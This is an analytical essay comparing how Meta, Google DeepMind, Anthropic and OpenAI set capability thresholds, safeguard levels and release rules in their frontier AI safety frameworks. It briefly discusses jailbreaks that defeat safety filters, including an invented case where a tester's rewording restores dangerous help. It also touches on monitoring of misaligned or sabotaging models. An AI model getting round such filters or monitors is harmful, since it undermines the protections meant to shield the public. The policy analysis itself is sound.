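| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | Finding and exploiting flaws that would take human experts a month or more, at much less than the black-market price or in a short time |
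| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running scams | Automating a scam from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the black-market price |
| Chemical and biological 1: known medium-impact weapons spread to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups manage complex scientific work, or reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures |
| Chemical and biological 2: high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, in the hands of skilled people | A well-resourced group produces such an agent at scale, or improves a lesser one to match it |
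| Chemical and biological 3: new kinds of high-impact biological weapon | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up the development of a new agent |

Zach Stein-Perlman's forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025) listed the same six outcomes and three risk levels when the framework first appeared, so neither count changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1.

Meta gave several reasons for starting with outcomes. Capabilities change as the technology develops, but the disasters people want to avoid stay much the same, so thresholds tied to outcomes should last longer. A short list of outcomes also lets the company concentrate on the most urgent dangers. Because the same ability can be used for good or harm, Meta also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model merely for having a particular ability. Meta's framework leaves out AI systems that act against their users' wishes,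 and it treats automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities.

Meta first runs what it calls an absence validation test, which checks whether a model performs well enough on the enabling capabilities to make any scenario possible. If not, training continues. Otherwise, Meta runs further evaluations and then assigns a level. These evaluations may include uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing resources.

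| Level | Help the model gives | Required action | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a threat scenario | Release, with whatever mitigations the tests and the kind of release call for | Depends on how Meta releases the model |
| High | Significant help, without making any listed scenario possible | Do not release; apply mitigations to bring the risk down to Moderate | Access for a core research team only, with protection against theft |
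| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Access for a small number of experts, with protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

Meta calls all three of these risk thresholds. Moderate is the band beneath the threshold for High, so the framework has two thresholds, three bands and two operative levels. The operative levels correspond closely to a developer's decisions about whether to release each model and whether to keep building it. This suits Meta, which often publishes its model weights and can't take them back once they are public. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement that came with the framework, says open-sourcing AI "is not optional".

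When a model appears to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to Moderate. It also runs a threat modelling exercise to check whether any other barrier would still prevent the catastrophe, because each scenario covers only one essential part of the path. A group might succeed at the laboratory work and still have no way to obtain the material. If Meta finds another barrier, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, and the model can drop to High. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations.

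This is somewhat reasonable, since Meta has little reason to abandon a model if the catastrophe still can't happen. But it lets Meta add to the conditions for Critical after a model has met them, when stopping would cost the company most. Meta also admits that the science of evaluation is too weak to set numerical limits on uplift, so senior staff approve the final judgement.

### One model under both frameworks

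Larch, an invented model, can break into a badly defended small business from start to finish for a few dollars. Working with a skilled team, it reduces the cost of attacking a national hospital network from $2 million with 2024 tools to $150,000. It can't get through a well-defended network without the team. In biology it does about as well as a good textbook, and it is too weak at research to speed up AI development much.

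Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind would find that Larch had reached the cyber autonomy 1 and cyber uplift 1 CCLs but none of the other five. It would protect the weights to SL2 and write safety cases for the two cyber risks. The poor biology results would lead only to more routine tests, and Larch would have no overall rating.

Meta would disregard the attacks on small businesses because none of its outcomes involves poorly defended victims. It would rate Larch High based on the hospital network, where Larch gives significant help towards Cyber 1 without carrying out the whole attack. One serious scenario is enough for that rating, so Larch's weakness in biology wouldn't lower it.

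| Situation | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Meta, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larch as described | Two cyber CCLs reached | High |
| Filters on a service that the company runs now block the help reliably | Still at both CCLs, and may release if the governance body approves the safety case | Falls to Moderate, and may release |
| The company wants to publish the weights | Needs a safety case that holds although users can remove the safeguards | High again for that kind of release, because the filters no longer work |
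| A later Larch completes the hospital attack alone | Still the same two CCLs | Critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk, and development stops |
| A rival has already released a model just as capable | Still at both CCLs, though Google DeepMind may lower the recommended security | Possibly Moderate, since Larch adds little |

The second row reflects when each company assigns its label. Google DeepMind judges capability with the CCL and the remaining risk with the safety case, and outsiders could in principle learn about each. Meta combines the two in one label, so "Moderate" can describe either a harmless model or a dangerous one with good filters.

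The row for the later Larch matters most for counting tiers. Google DeepMind had more thresholds in total than Meta, but none above its two cyber CCLs, so a model with much more dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger no further specified duty. Google DeepMind's response plan might still include a pause, whereas Meta's Critical level specifies the point at which work has to stop.

### Objection to Google DeepMind: no common measure

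Google DeepMind's thresholds don't show how the danger in one domain compares with that in another. One CCL refers to mass casualties, another to the cost of an attack, and another to the rate of AI progress, while the two deceptive alignment CCLs depend on what Google DeepMind can't rule out. CBRN uplift 1 and cyber uplift 1 both call for SL2, but they aren't necessarily equally dangerous, because Google DeepMind chose the security levels partly by who might steal the weights and partly by the harm to innovation.

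Critics of later versions have made much the same complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from older high-risk industries. It gave Google DeepMind 10 percent for describing the risk it would tolerate, because the company left "heightened risk of severe harm" undefined, but a much higher score for tying its thresholds to RAND's levels. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it.

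A common unit would solve this, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm. For each way of causing harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does:

*expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success*

A model's danger is measured by how much it adds to expected harm. For example, suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, expected harm rises to $120 million, of which the model is responsible for $100 million. This figure is then adjusted for how the company releases the model, with published weights likely to count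 for more than a service the company controls. A company could set one limit in dollars or deaths and apply it to every domain.

The same paper largely answers this objection. Anterola and colleagues could work the method through only for cyberattack, and there they chose the parameter values themselves, for illustration. In biology they found too little evidence to support any number. For AI research they abandoned expected harm and used the rate of progress, as Google DeepMind does. Thresholds that can't be compared may be the best available for now. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar trade-off, in which capability thresholds measure risk less directly than thresholds based on likelihood and severity but are easier to test.

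### Objection to Meta: the word "uniquely"

Three days after Meta published its framework, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) criticized the phrase "uniquely enable" as unclear. It asked whether Meta's model would still count if another company's model could do the same thing, or if a small group of human experts could do so without AI.

Meta's appendix narrows the Critical threshold by saying that a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Any equally capable rival that is already available could therefore keep a model out of Critical. The baseline for uplift, which decides between Moderate and High, also includes existing AI models. Stein-Perlman called this a loophole, because Meta could release a model that was dangerous in the same ways as one already in use. This is the "risk creep" that a moving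 baseline allows. Stelling and colleagues made the same point about Meta's promise to stop development. They still rated that promise among the clearest of the twelve, and praised Meta as one of only two companies to publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

Meta's reasoning is stronger for its High threshold, which concerns whether to release a model, than for Critical. If the same help is freely available elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm, and a company that stopped work for that reason would mostly lose customers to competitors. But Critical concerns a model that would make a catastrophe possible, and a second such model still adds risk, for example because its weights could also be stolen.

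The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta investigates further only if a model has all of a scenario's enabling capabilities, so a model that helped greatly with one important step could escape scrutiny. Meta reasons that the catastrophe remains out of reach if one essential ability is missing. This holds if the attacker has only the model, but a chemist who needs help with one step may already have everything else. A model that gave this help should meet Meta's definition of High, which requires only significant help with key tasks, if Meta's testers get as far as applying it.

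The line between Meta's High and Critical levels is blurred. In several scenarios, the model only makes existing crimes much cheaper. For example, skilled gangs already run long scams. A model that cut their costs enough would give them significant help, which is High, and would also make such a scam possible at a price nobody could manage before, which is Critical. The level depends on what "significantly less" than the black-market price means, and Meta gives no figure.

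Stein-Perlman doubted that the duty to stop would ever take effect. A model is Critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes the context. It could therefore avoid the Critical label by planning a narrower release, or by pointing to heavy mitigations that would make the model safe but ruin the product. Stein-Perlman expected the framework mainly to lead Meta to keep the weights of dangerous models private when it would otherwise have published them, and to provide any outside access through a service with reasonable protection against misuse.

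## October 2024 to May 2025: Anthropic separates capability thresholds from safeguard levels

Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy with version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". Labels such as "ASL-3" had previously referred to both a model's capabilities and the precautions it required. Under version 2.0 they referred only to precautions, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined which precautions a model needed. Anthropic revised the policy again in March and May 2025, and then applied ASL-3 for the first time.

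### Thresholds on one list, safeguards on another

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) specifies the safeguards required at each capability threshold. These include a deployment standard and a security standard, and reaching a threshold can raise one without raising the other.

Version 2.0 had two thresholds. A model reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. It then had to meet both the ASL-3 deployment and security standards.

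A model reached the AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for such a model, but not ASL-3 deployment measures. It also expected to require protection against theft by states and a strong argument about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

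Anthropic said the split allowed "more targeted application of safeguards based on specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories". Under the 2023 policy, a model that could do a junior researcher's job but knew little biology would have needed every ASL-3 measure if it reached ASL-3, including tests in which experts tried to get weapons advice from it. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must protect that model's weights from theft but can skip the weapons safeguards, which seems sensible because the model couldn't give useful weapons advice anyway.

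The weapons threshold also now has a fixed baseline, the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic compares what attackers with money and up to a year could do using the model with what they could do using those resources, so better defences no longer move the threshold. However, Anthropic might still lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate.

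Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had one by then. It listed them as an ability to investigate because it did not yet know where the threshold should be, and because models might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. This was narrower than in 2023, when experts testing an ASL-3 model's safeguards also had to try to get its help with cyberattacks. Anthropic left out persuasion because it did not think it understood the risk well enough.

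### From a test result to a safeguard

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff first check whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one they fully tested, meaning that it has had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If so, they map the ways people could misuse it, test it with its refusal training removed, and estimate informally how much it will improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the evidence shows that the model is far enough below each threshold.

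If the evidence does not show that a model is below a capability threshold, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it. In 2023 a model's results on listed tasks could put it at ASL-3, whereas now Anthropic has to make a case for leaving a model at ASL-2. The new burden of proof is better, but the decision now depends on the judgement of two executives instead of a fixed score.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for dropping the more exact rules. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Testing every three months had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety margin, which it could not yet predict with confidence.

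The duty to pause also became narrower. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training if a warning sign appeared during training and ASL-3 containment was not ready. Under version 2.0, it can first use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those fail, it must withdraw the model or delete the weights. It pauses training a new model only when that model becomes at least as capable as one that already needs ASL-3 security, and only until the security is in place.

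### The autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint

In 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help were enough to put it at ASL-3. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can independently complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

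Anthropic would then test for the full AI research threshold, describe the safeguards for that threshold in more detail, reconsider its list of thresholds and publish an update on its progress. It would also "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" ASL-3 security. The checkpoint also saves work, because a model that has not reached it can't have reached the AI research threshold.

Anthropic explained that it had adopted the old threshold as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not need ASL-3. This is plausible, because a model that can do a few hours of programming may still be a long way from keeping itself running while people try to shut it down. But Anthropic did not publish the analysis behind its conclusion, and the change removed a duty. Anthropic now only has to aim for ASL-3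 security on a model that would once have required it, until the model crosses one of the full thresholds.

### March 2025: four thresholds

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, doubled the number of thresholds. It renamed the existing weapons threshold CBRN-3 and added a second, CBRN-4, for models that substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic defined substantial help as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

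Anthropic also split the AI research threshold at the "or". Doing the work of an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5. Anthropic measures acceleration by "effective scaling", which combines all the main sources of progress. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power for the leading models grew about 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and that improvements after training were worth 3 times:

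*4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year*

A model reaches AI R&D-5 if two years of progress, at a rate of 35 times a year, happen or are projected to happen in one year. That is a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. The last of the three factors behind the 35-fold rate was an informal estimate, so the threshold is much less exact than these figures make it look.

| Ability | Security | Deployment | Other duties |
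|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | – |
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Anthropic would describe ASL-4 later |
| AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 | No increase | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4 | No increase specified | The same kind of case, expected |
| Autonomy checkpoint | Aim to be at or near ASL-3 | No increase | Test for the AI research thresholds; publish an update |
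| Cyberattack | No increase | No increase | Continued testing and assessment |

The threshold numbers are easy to misread because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected even the entry-level researcher threshold to require more than ASL-3 security, but when it introduced the split in version 2.1, it set the requirement at ASL-3.

ASL-4 was still unspecified beyond the aim of stopping state-backed thieves. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Taken literally, the promise required Anthropic to stop at CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 until it had written those descriptions. To keep it, Anthropic would have to predict a model's capabilities before training it.

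In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define each safety level before training a model at the level below. Version 2.0 kept a form of this promise. Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds, and it promised to check any model that needed ASL-3 against them before deploying it. Version 2.1 set the ASL-4 thresholds and dropped the general promise to define levels in advance.

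Anthropic explained that keeping it would add needless complexity, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds, add any at which the new safeguards would fall short, and check that the model was well below them.

Anthropic's table supports the premise, since its four thresholds call for four different combinations of safeguards. A company that tries to define "level 4" in every domain at once may invent levels to fill the gaps. But the old promise did not depend on grouping domains this way. Anthropic could have committed to define the abilities that would make ASL-3 inadequate, and write tests for them, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3.

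The new commitment keeps part of the earlier one, but it drops the promise to have the tests ready. It also lets Anthropic write new thresholds "in parallel with" the upgrade, when the model may already be finished and waiting for release.

### May 2025: a narrower security standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed one footnote. ASL-3 security had covered theft of model weights by Anthropic's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exception to every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, a term Anthropic defines as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

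Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reprints the changelog that gives the full reason. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. At AI R&D-4 the main danger is sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft. The AI R&D-4 argument is sound, but the CBRN-3 argument is weaker because a single insider who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

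### Counting the two lists

| | 1.0 (2023) | 2.0 (October 2024) | 2.1 (March 2025) | 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 2, with two routes to the upper one | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Listed abilities that do not raise safeguards automatically | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Named safeguard levels | 5 | 3 (ASL-2 to ASL-4) | 3 | 3 |
| Safeguard levels with written measures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operative levels | 2 on one scale | 1 in each domain | 1 in each domain | 1 in each domain |

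Anthropic added thresholds but no safeguards above ASL-3, so ASL-2 and ASL-3 were the only levels with written measures in all four versions. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 would take effect only once Anthropic wrote the ASL-4 standards.

The fall in the number of operative levels in 2024 had no practical effect. Version 2.0 no longer mentioned ASL-1, which made ASL-2 the lowest level, and every Anthropic model was already at ASL-2. The looser checkpoint, the missing safety margin and the exception for insiders did change Anthropic's duties, but the table barely shows these changes.

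### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, and made it the first model to run under ASL-3. The only threshold in question was CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4 with two other models.

| Model | Results bearing on CBRN-3 | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
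| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Some improvement on stand-in tasks for making biological weapons | Far enough below; ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Modest further improvement | Not close; ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Much stronger, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and more worrying in sessions with experts | Could not rule it out; ASL-3 |

Some outside testers said that Opus 4's behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. It said that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold, and that it might go back to ASL-2 if Opus 4 turned out to be below. Anthropic did conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

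Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 was only partly the proactive step that *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes. Anthropic had chosen to start building the protections after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it knew it would need them. But its policy required the stronger safeguards for any model it could not show to be sufficiently far below a threshold, so it had to activate them once tests could not show this for Opus 4.

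The split let Anthropic apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without saying that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Under the 2023 vocabulary, "ASL-3" would have been a claim about the model itself.

The main new deployment measure was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Opus 4's replies as they appear and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably defeat the protections across many questions. Biosecurity experts consulted by Anthropic said that making such a weapon takes a long time and often fails at some bottleneck, so an attacker would need help over many conversations. The classifiers were not meant to stop someone from looking up the chemical formula for sarin,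 which is easy to find elsewhere.

Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and a process for fixing jailbreaks within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate needs could get exemptions from some filters. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

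Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needs the model weights must give a reason, and a second person must approve the request. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. The weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its staff to work on security, and reported 5.2 percent.

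### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of breaking a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the levels now referred to safeguards. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and that the policy still lacked them.

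The two sides used "ASL-4" to mean different things. Anthropic had by then described the abilities that would call for ASL-4, so the accusation was too broad as first made. But Anthropic's new definition made ASL-4 a set of safeguards, and it had not written those. When it announced its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define both the abilities and the safeguards.

A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution. It probably had not, and in any case it had withdrawn the promise seven weeks earlier. The better objection is that Anthropic withdrew the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, since by March 2025 it already thought its models would soon be near or past CBRN-3.

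Anthropic was also not fully open about the change. In the changelog at the end of version 2.1, it states that it dropped the commitment and explains why, but its website summary mentions only the new commitment that replaced it. Obsolete accepted that a company should be able to revise a safety plan and credited Anthropic with keeping most of its commitments, but it wanted clearer notice of any change important enough to require consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

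The spokesperson pointed to the existing process of board approval and consultation with the Trust. That process provides some check, but it was not working as planned. According to a TIME report that Obsolete cited, the Trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

Mowshowitz repeated the complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and stopped defining future levels in advance. Mowshowitz said the requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient" and thought it better to give up a commitment openly than to change the policy silently just before a release. Version 2.2 partly fits that description. Anthropic changed its insider rule eight days before releasing the first model the rule applied to, but it published the change and its reasons.

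## April 2025: OpenAI replaces four levels with High and Critical

Two weeks after Anthropic doubled its number of thresholds, OpenAI reduced its own in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025. OpenAI had been scoring models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. It now asked only whether a model had reached High or Critical in any of three. Counted the same way, the number of bands fell from four to three (below High, High and Critical). The line OpenAI removed, between Low and Medium, had not triggered any duties. OpenAI also changed its release rule, which mattered more.

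### Two thresholds in three categories

OpenAI defined High and Critical in general terms, then applied the definitions to each category. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

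| Category | High | Critical | Protections at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
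| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
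| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

At the Critical level in every category, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It would then need those protections during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. OpenAI had not yet written the standard, said it had no Critical models, and expected to update the framework before it had one. Critical still counts as an operative level because the default duty is to stop. OpenAI announced its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, two weeks after Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version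 of the framework was on the way.

There are two ways to reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is a new generation of models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. If a generation took four weeks, three months at that pace would bring three generations before OpenAI could confirm that it had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, put the number at four or more, since each new model could speed up work on the next.

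The protections OpenAI specifies for High models also vary by category. Its general rule is that any High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, but for self-improvement the only specific protection it lists is security. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to a model rated High for self-improvement as long as nobody could steal it. Under the 2023 framework, known as the Beta, OpenAI could not release a model rated High for autonomy until mitigations had lowered its rating to Medium.

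### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that OpenAI needs deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.

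If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. For misuse, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims:

- users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, even with tricks;
- monitoring would catch them before they did an unacceptable amount of harm;
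- the people who have access would not misuse it.

The advisory group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or someone they name decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### OpenAI's reason for dropping Low and Medium

OpenAI explains the change in one sentence of the change log at the back of version 2, saying it removed the terms Low and Medium because those levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "streamlined" the levels to two thresholds "that map to specific operational commitments", but did not name the levels it had dropped. It did not argue that four levels were too many in principle, or that its tests could not tell Low from Medium.

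The claim that Medium played no operational part is accurate for the Beta's rules, under which no duty began at that level. But it is hard to square with OpenAI's report that it strengthened its safeguards for o1 partly because the model scored Medium in two categories.

In May 2024, OpenAI's *OpenAI safety update* also publicly promised not to release a model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safeguards brought its score "back to 'Medium'". The promise makes sense only if OpenAI meant the top of the Medium band, where High begins. Read literally, the wording refers to the line between Low and Medium, but a model that had just crossed that line would already be at Medium. Naming only thresholds avoids this ambiguity, because only one line is called High.

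### Four bands become three

The Beta divided each category into four bands (Low, Medium, High and Critical), separated by three boundaries. Version 2 has two boundaries in each category and therefore three bands: an unnamed band for models below High, a band from High up to Critical, and Critical. Comparing "four levels" with "two thresholds" counts bands in the Beta but boundaries in Version 2.

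| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named levels | 4 | 2 |
| Bands in each category | 4 | 3 |
| Thresholds in each category | 3 | 2 |
| Categories | 4 | 3 |
| Thresholds in total | 12 | 6 |
| Operative levels in each category | 2 | 2 |
| Operative levels in total | 8 | 6 |

Removing the boundary between Low and Medium from the three surviving categories accounts for three of the six lost thresholds, and those three carried no duties. The other three belonged to persuasion, which OpenAI dropped as a category because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Two of those, High and Critical, did carry duties, so dropping persuasion accounts for the entire fall in operative levels from eight to six.

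Two other changes narrowed the remaining categories without changing the count. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive, to a new list of "research categories". These have no High or Critical thresholds, only possible responses and a promise of further study.

OpenAI also changed the definitions of the two remaining thresholds, which affected its duties more than the loss of Medium did. Under the Beta, a model was Critical if it let anyone at all create a known biological or chemical threat. Version 2 has no such clause, so the same model is now High, and OpenAI may keep developing it. Under the Beta, a model was also High if it helped an expert develop a new threat of any severity. In version 2, help to experts counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous, so a model that helps an expert design a weak new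 agent may now fall below both thresholds.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Critical became easier to reach. It used to require a model that could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", and it now requires success against many well-defended critical systems. Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged and thought the biological ones now made more sense. His view of the biological thresholds fits the earlier complaint that High and Critical were nearly the same, since removing the "anyone" clause moves them apart. But OpenAI widened the gap by relaxing the requirements on a very dangerous kind of model.

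### A different release rule

Under the Beta, OpenAI ran the same tests again on the safeguarded model to get a post-mitigation score, which decided whether it could release the model. Version 2 has no second score. A model that reaches High keeps that rating after safeguards are added, and OpenAI releases it if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI called its old method of re-running the tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman agreed, calling the old approach "deeply confused" and the new structure more sensible. Stein-Perlman explained that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks the dangerous question, so the model gets a reassuring score. An attacker who gets around the safeguards regains the full capability, which repeating the original tests may never show.

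Juniper is an invented model. Biology undergraduates using it without safeguards complete 60 of 100 practice tasks related to a known biological threat, compared with 20 for similar students using only tools available in 2021. OpenAI rates Juniper High. After OpenAI adds refusal training and filters, students using it complete 22 tasks. After two days of work, a hired tester finds a way to word requests that brings the number back up to 55. OpenAI's monitors would notice anyone using this wording and cut them off within an hour.

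Under the Beta, OpenAI had promised to test the safeguarded model against the "worst known case", which by now includes the trick. Juniper's second score should therefore be High, though a test that missed the trick might have scored it Low, and Juniper stays unreleased until OpenAI fixes the problem. Under version 2, the advisory group can accept the monitoring as sufficient if it judges that an hour's help is too little to make a weapon. That judgement may well be right, but OpenAI has set no pass mark for it.

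| Juniper's situation | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | High; no release | High; no release |
| Filters that testers cannot defeat | Medium or Low after mitigation; may release | Still High; may release if OpenAI finds the safeguards sufficient |
| A known trick defeats the filters, but monitors catch users within an hour | Probably High after mitigation; no release | High; may release if OpenAI finds the monitoring sufficient |
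| Only vetted laboratories have access | May release if this brings the score down to Medium | High; may release if OpenAI finds the users trustworthy enough |
| A weaker Juniper helps only trained experts, with known threats | Medium; may release with no added safeguards | Below High; may release with no added safeguards |
| A stronger Juniper lets people with no training create known threats | Critical; development stops unless mitigations bring the score down to High | High; development may continue |

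Dropping Medium removes the weaker Juniper's label but leaves OpenAI's duties unchanged. OpenAI gained freedom of action in the cases of the known trick and the stronger Juniper, but neither change shows up in the number of tiers.

Press coverage mostly conflated these changes. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". But the old limit applied only to risk after mitigation, whereas the new High label describes capability before mitigation.

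Mowshowitz called the new rule "a rather large retreat" and, a few lines later, not a functional change. Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI still adds safeguards until it considers the risk low enough, but the Beta had defined "low enough" in writing as a score below High on stated tests. OpenAI could have dropped the word "Medium" and kept that requirement, so the new release rule did not follow from the smaller number of levels.

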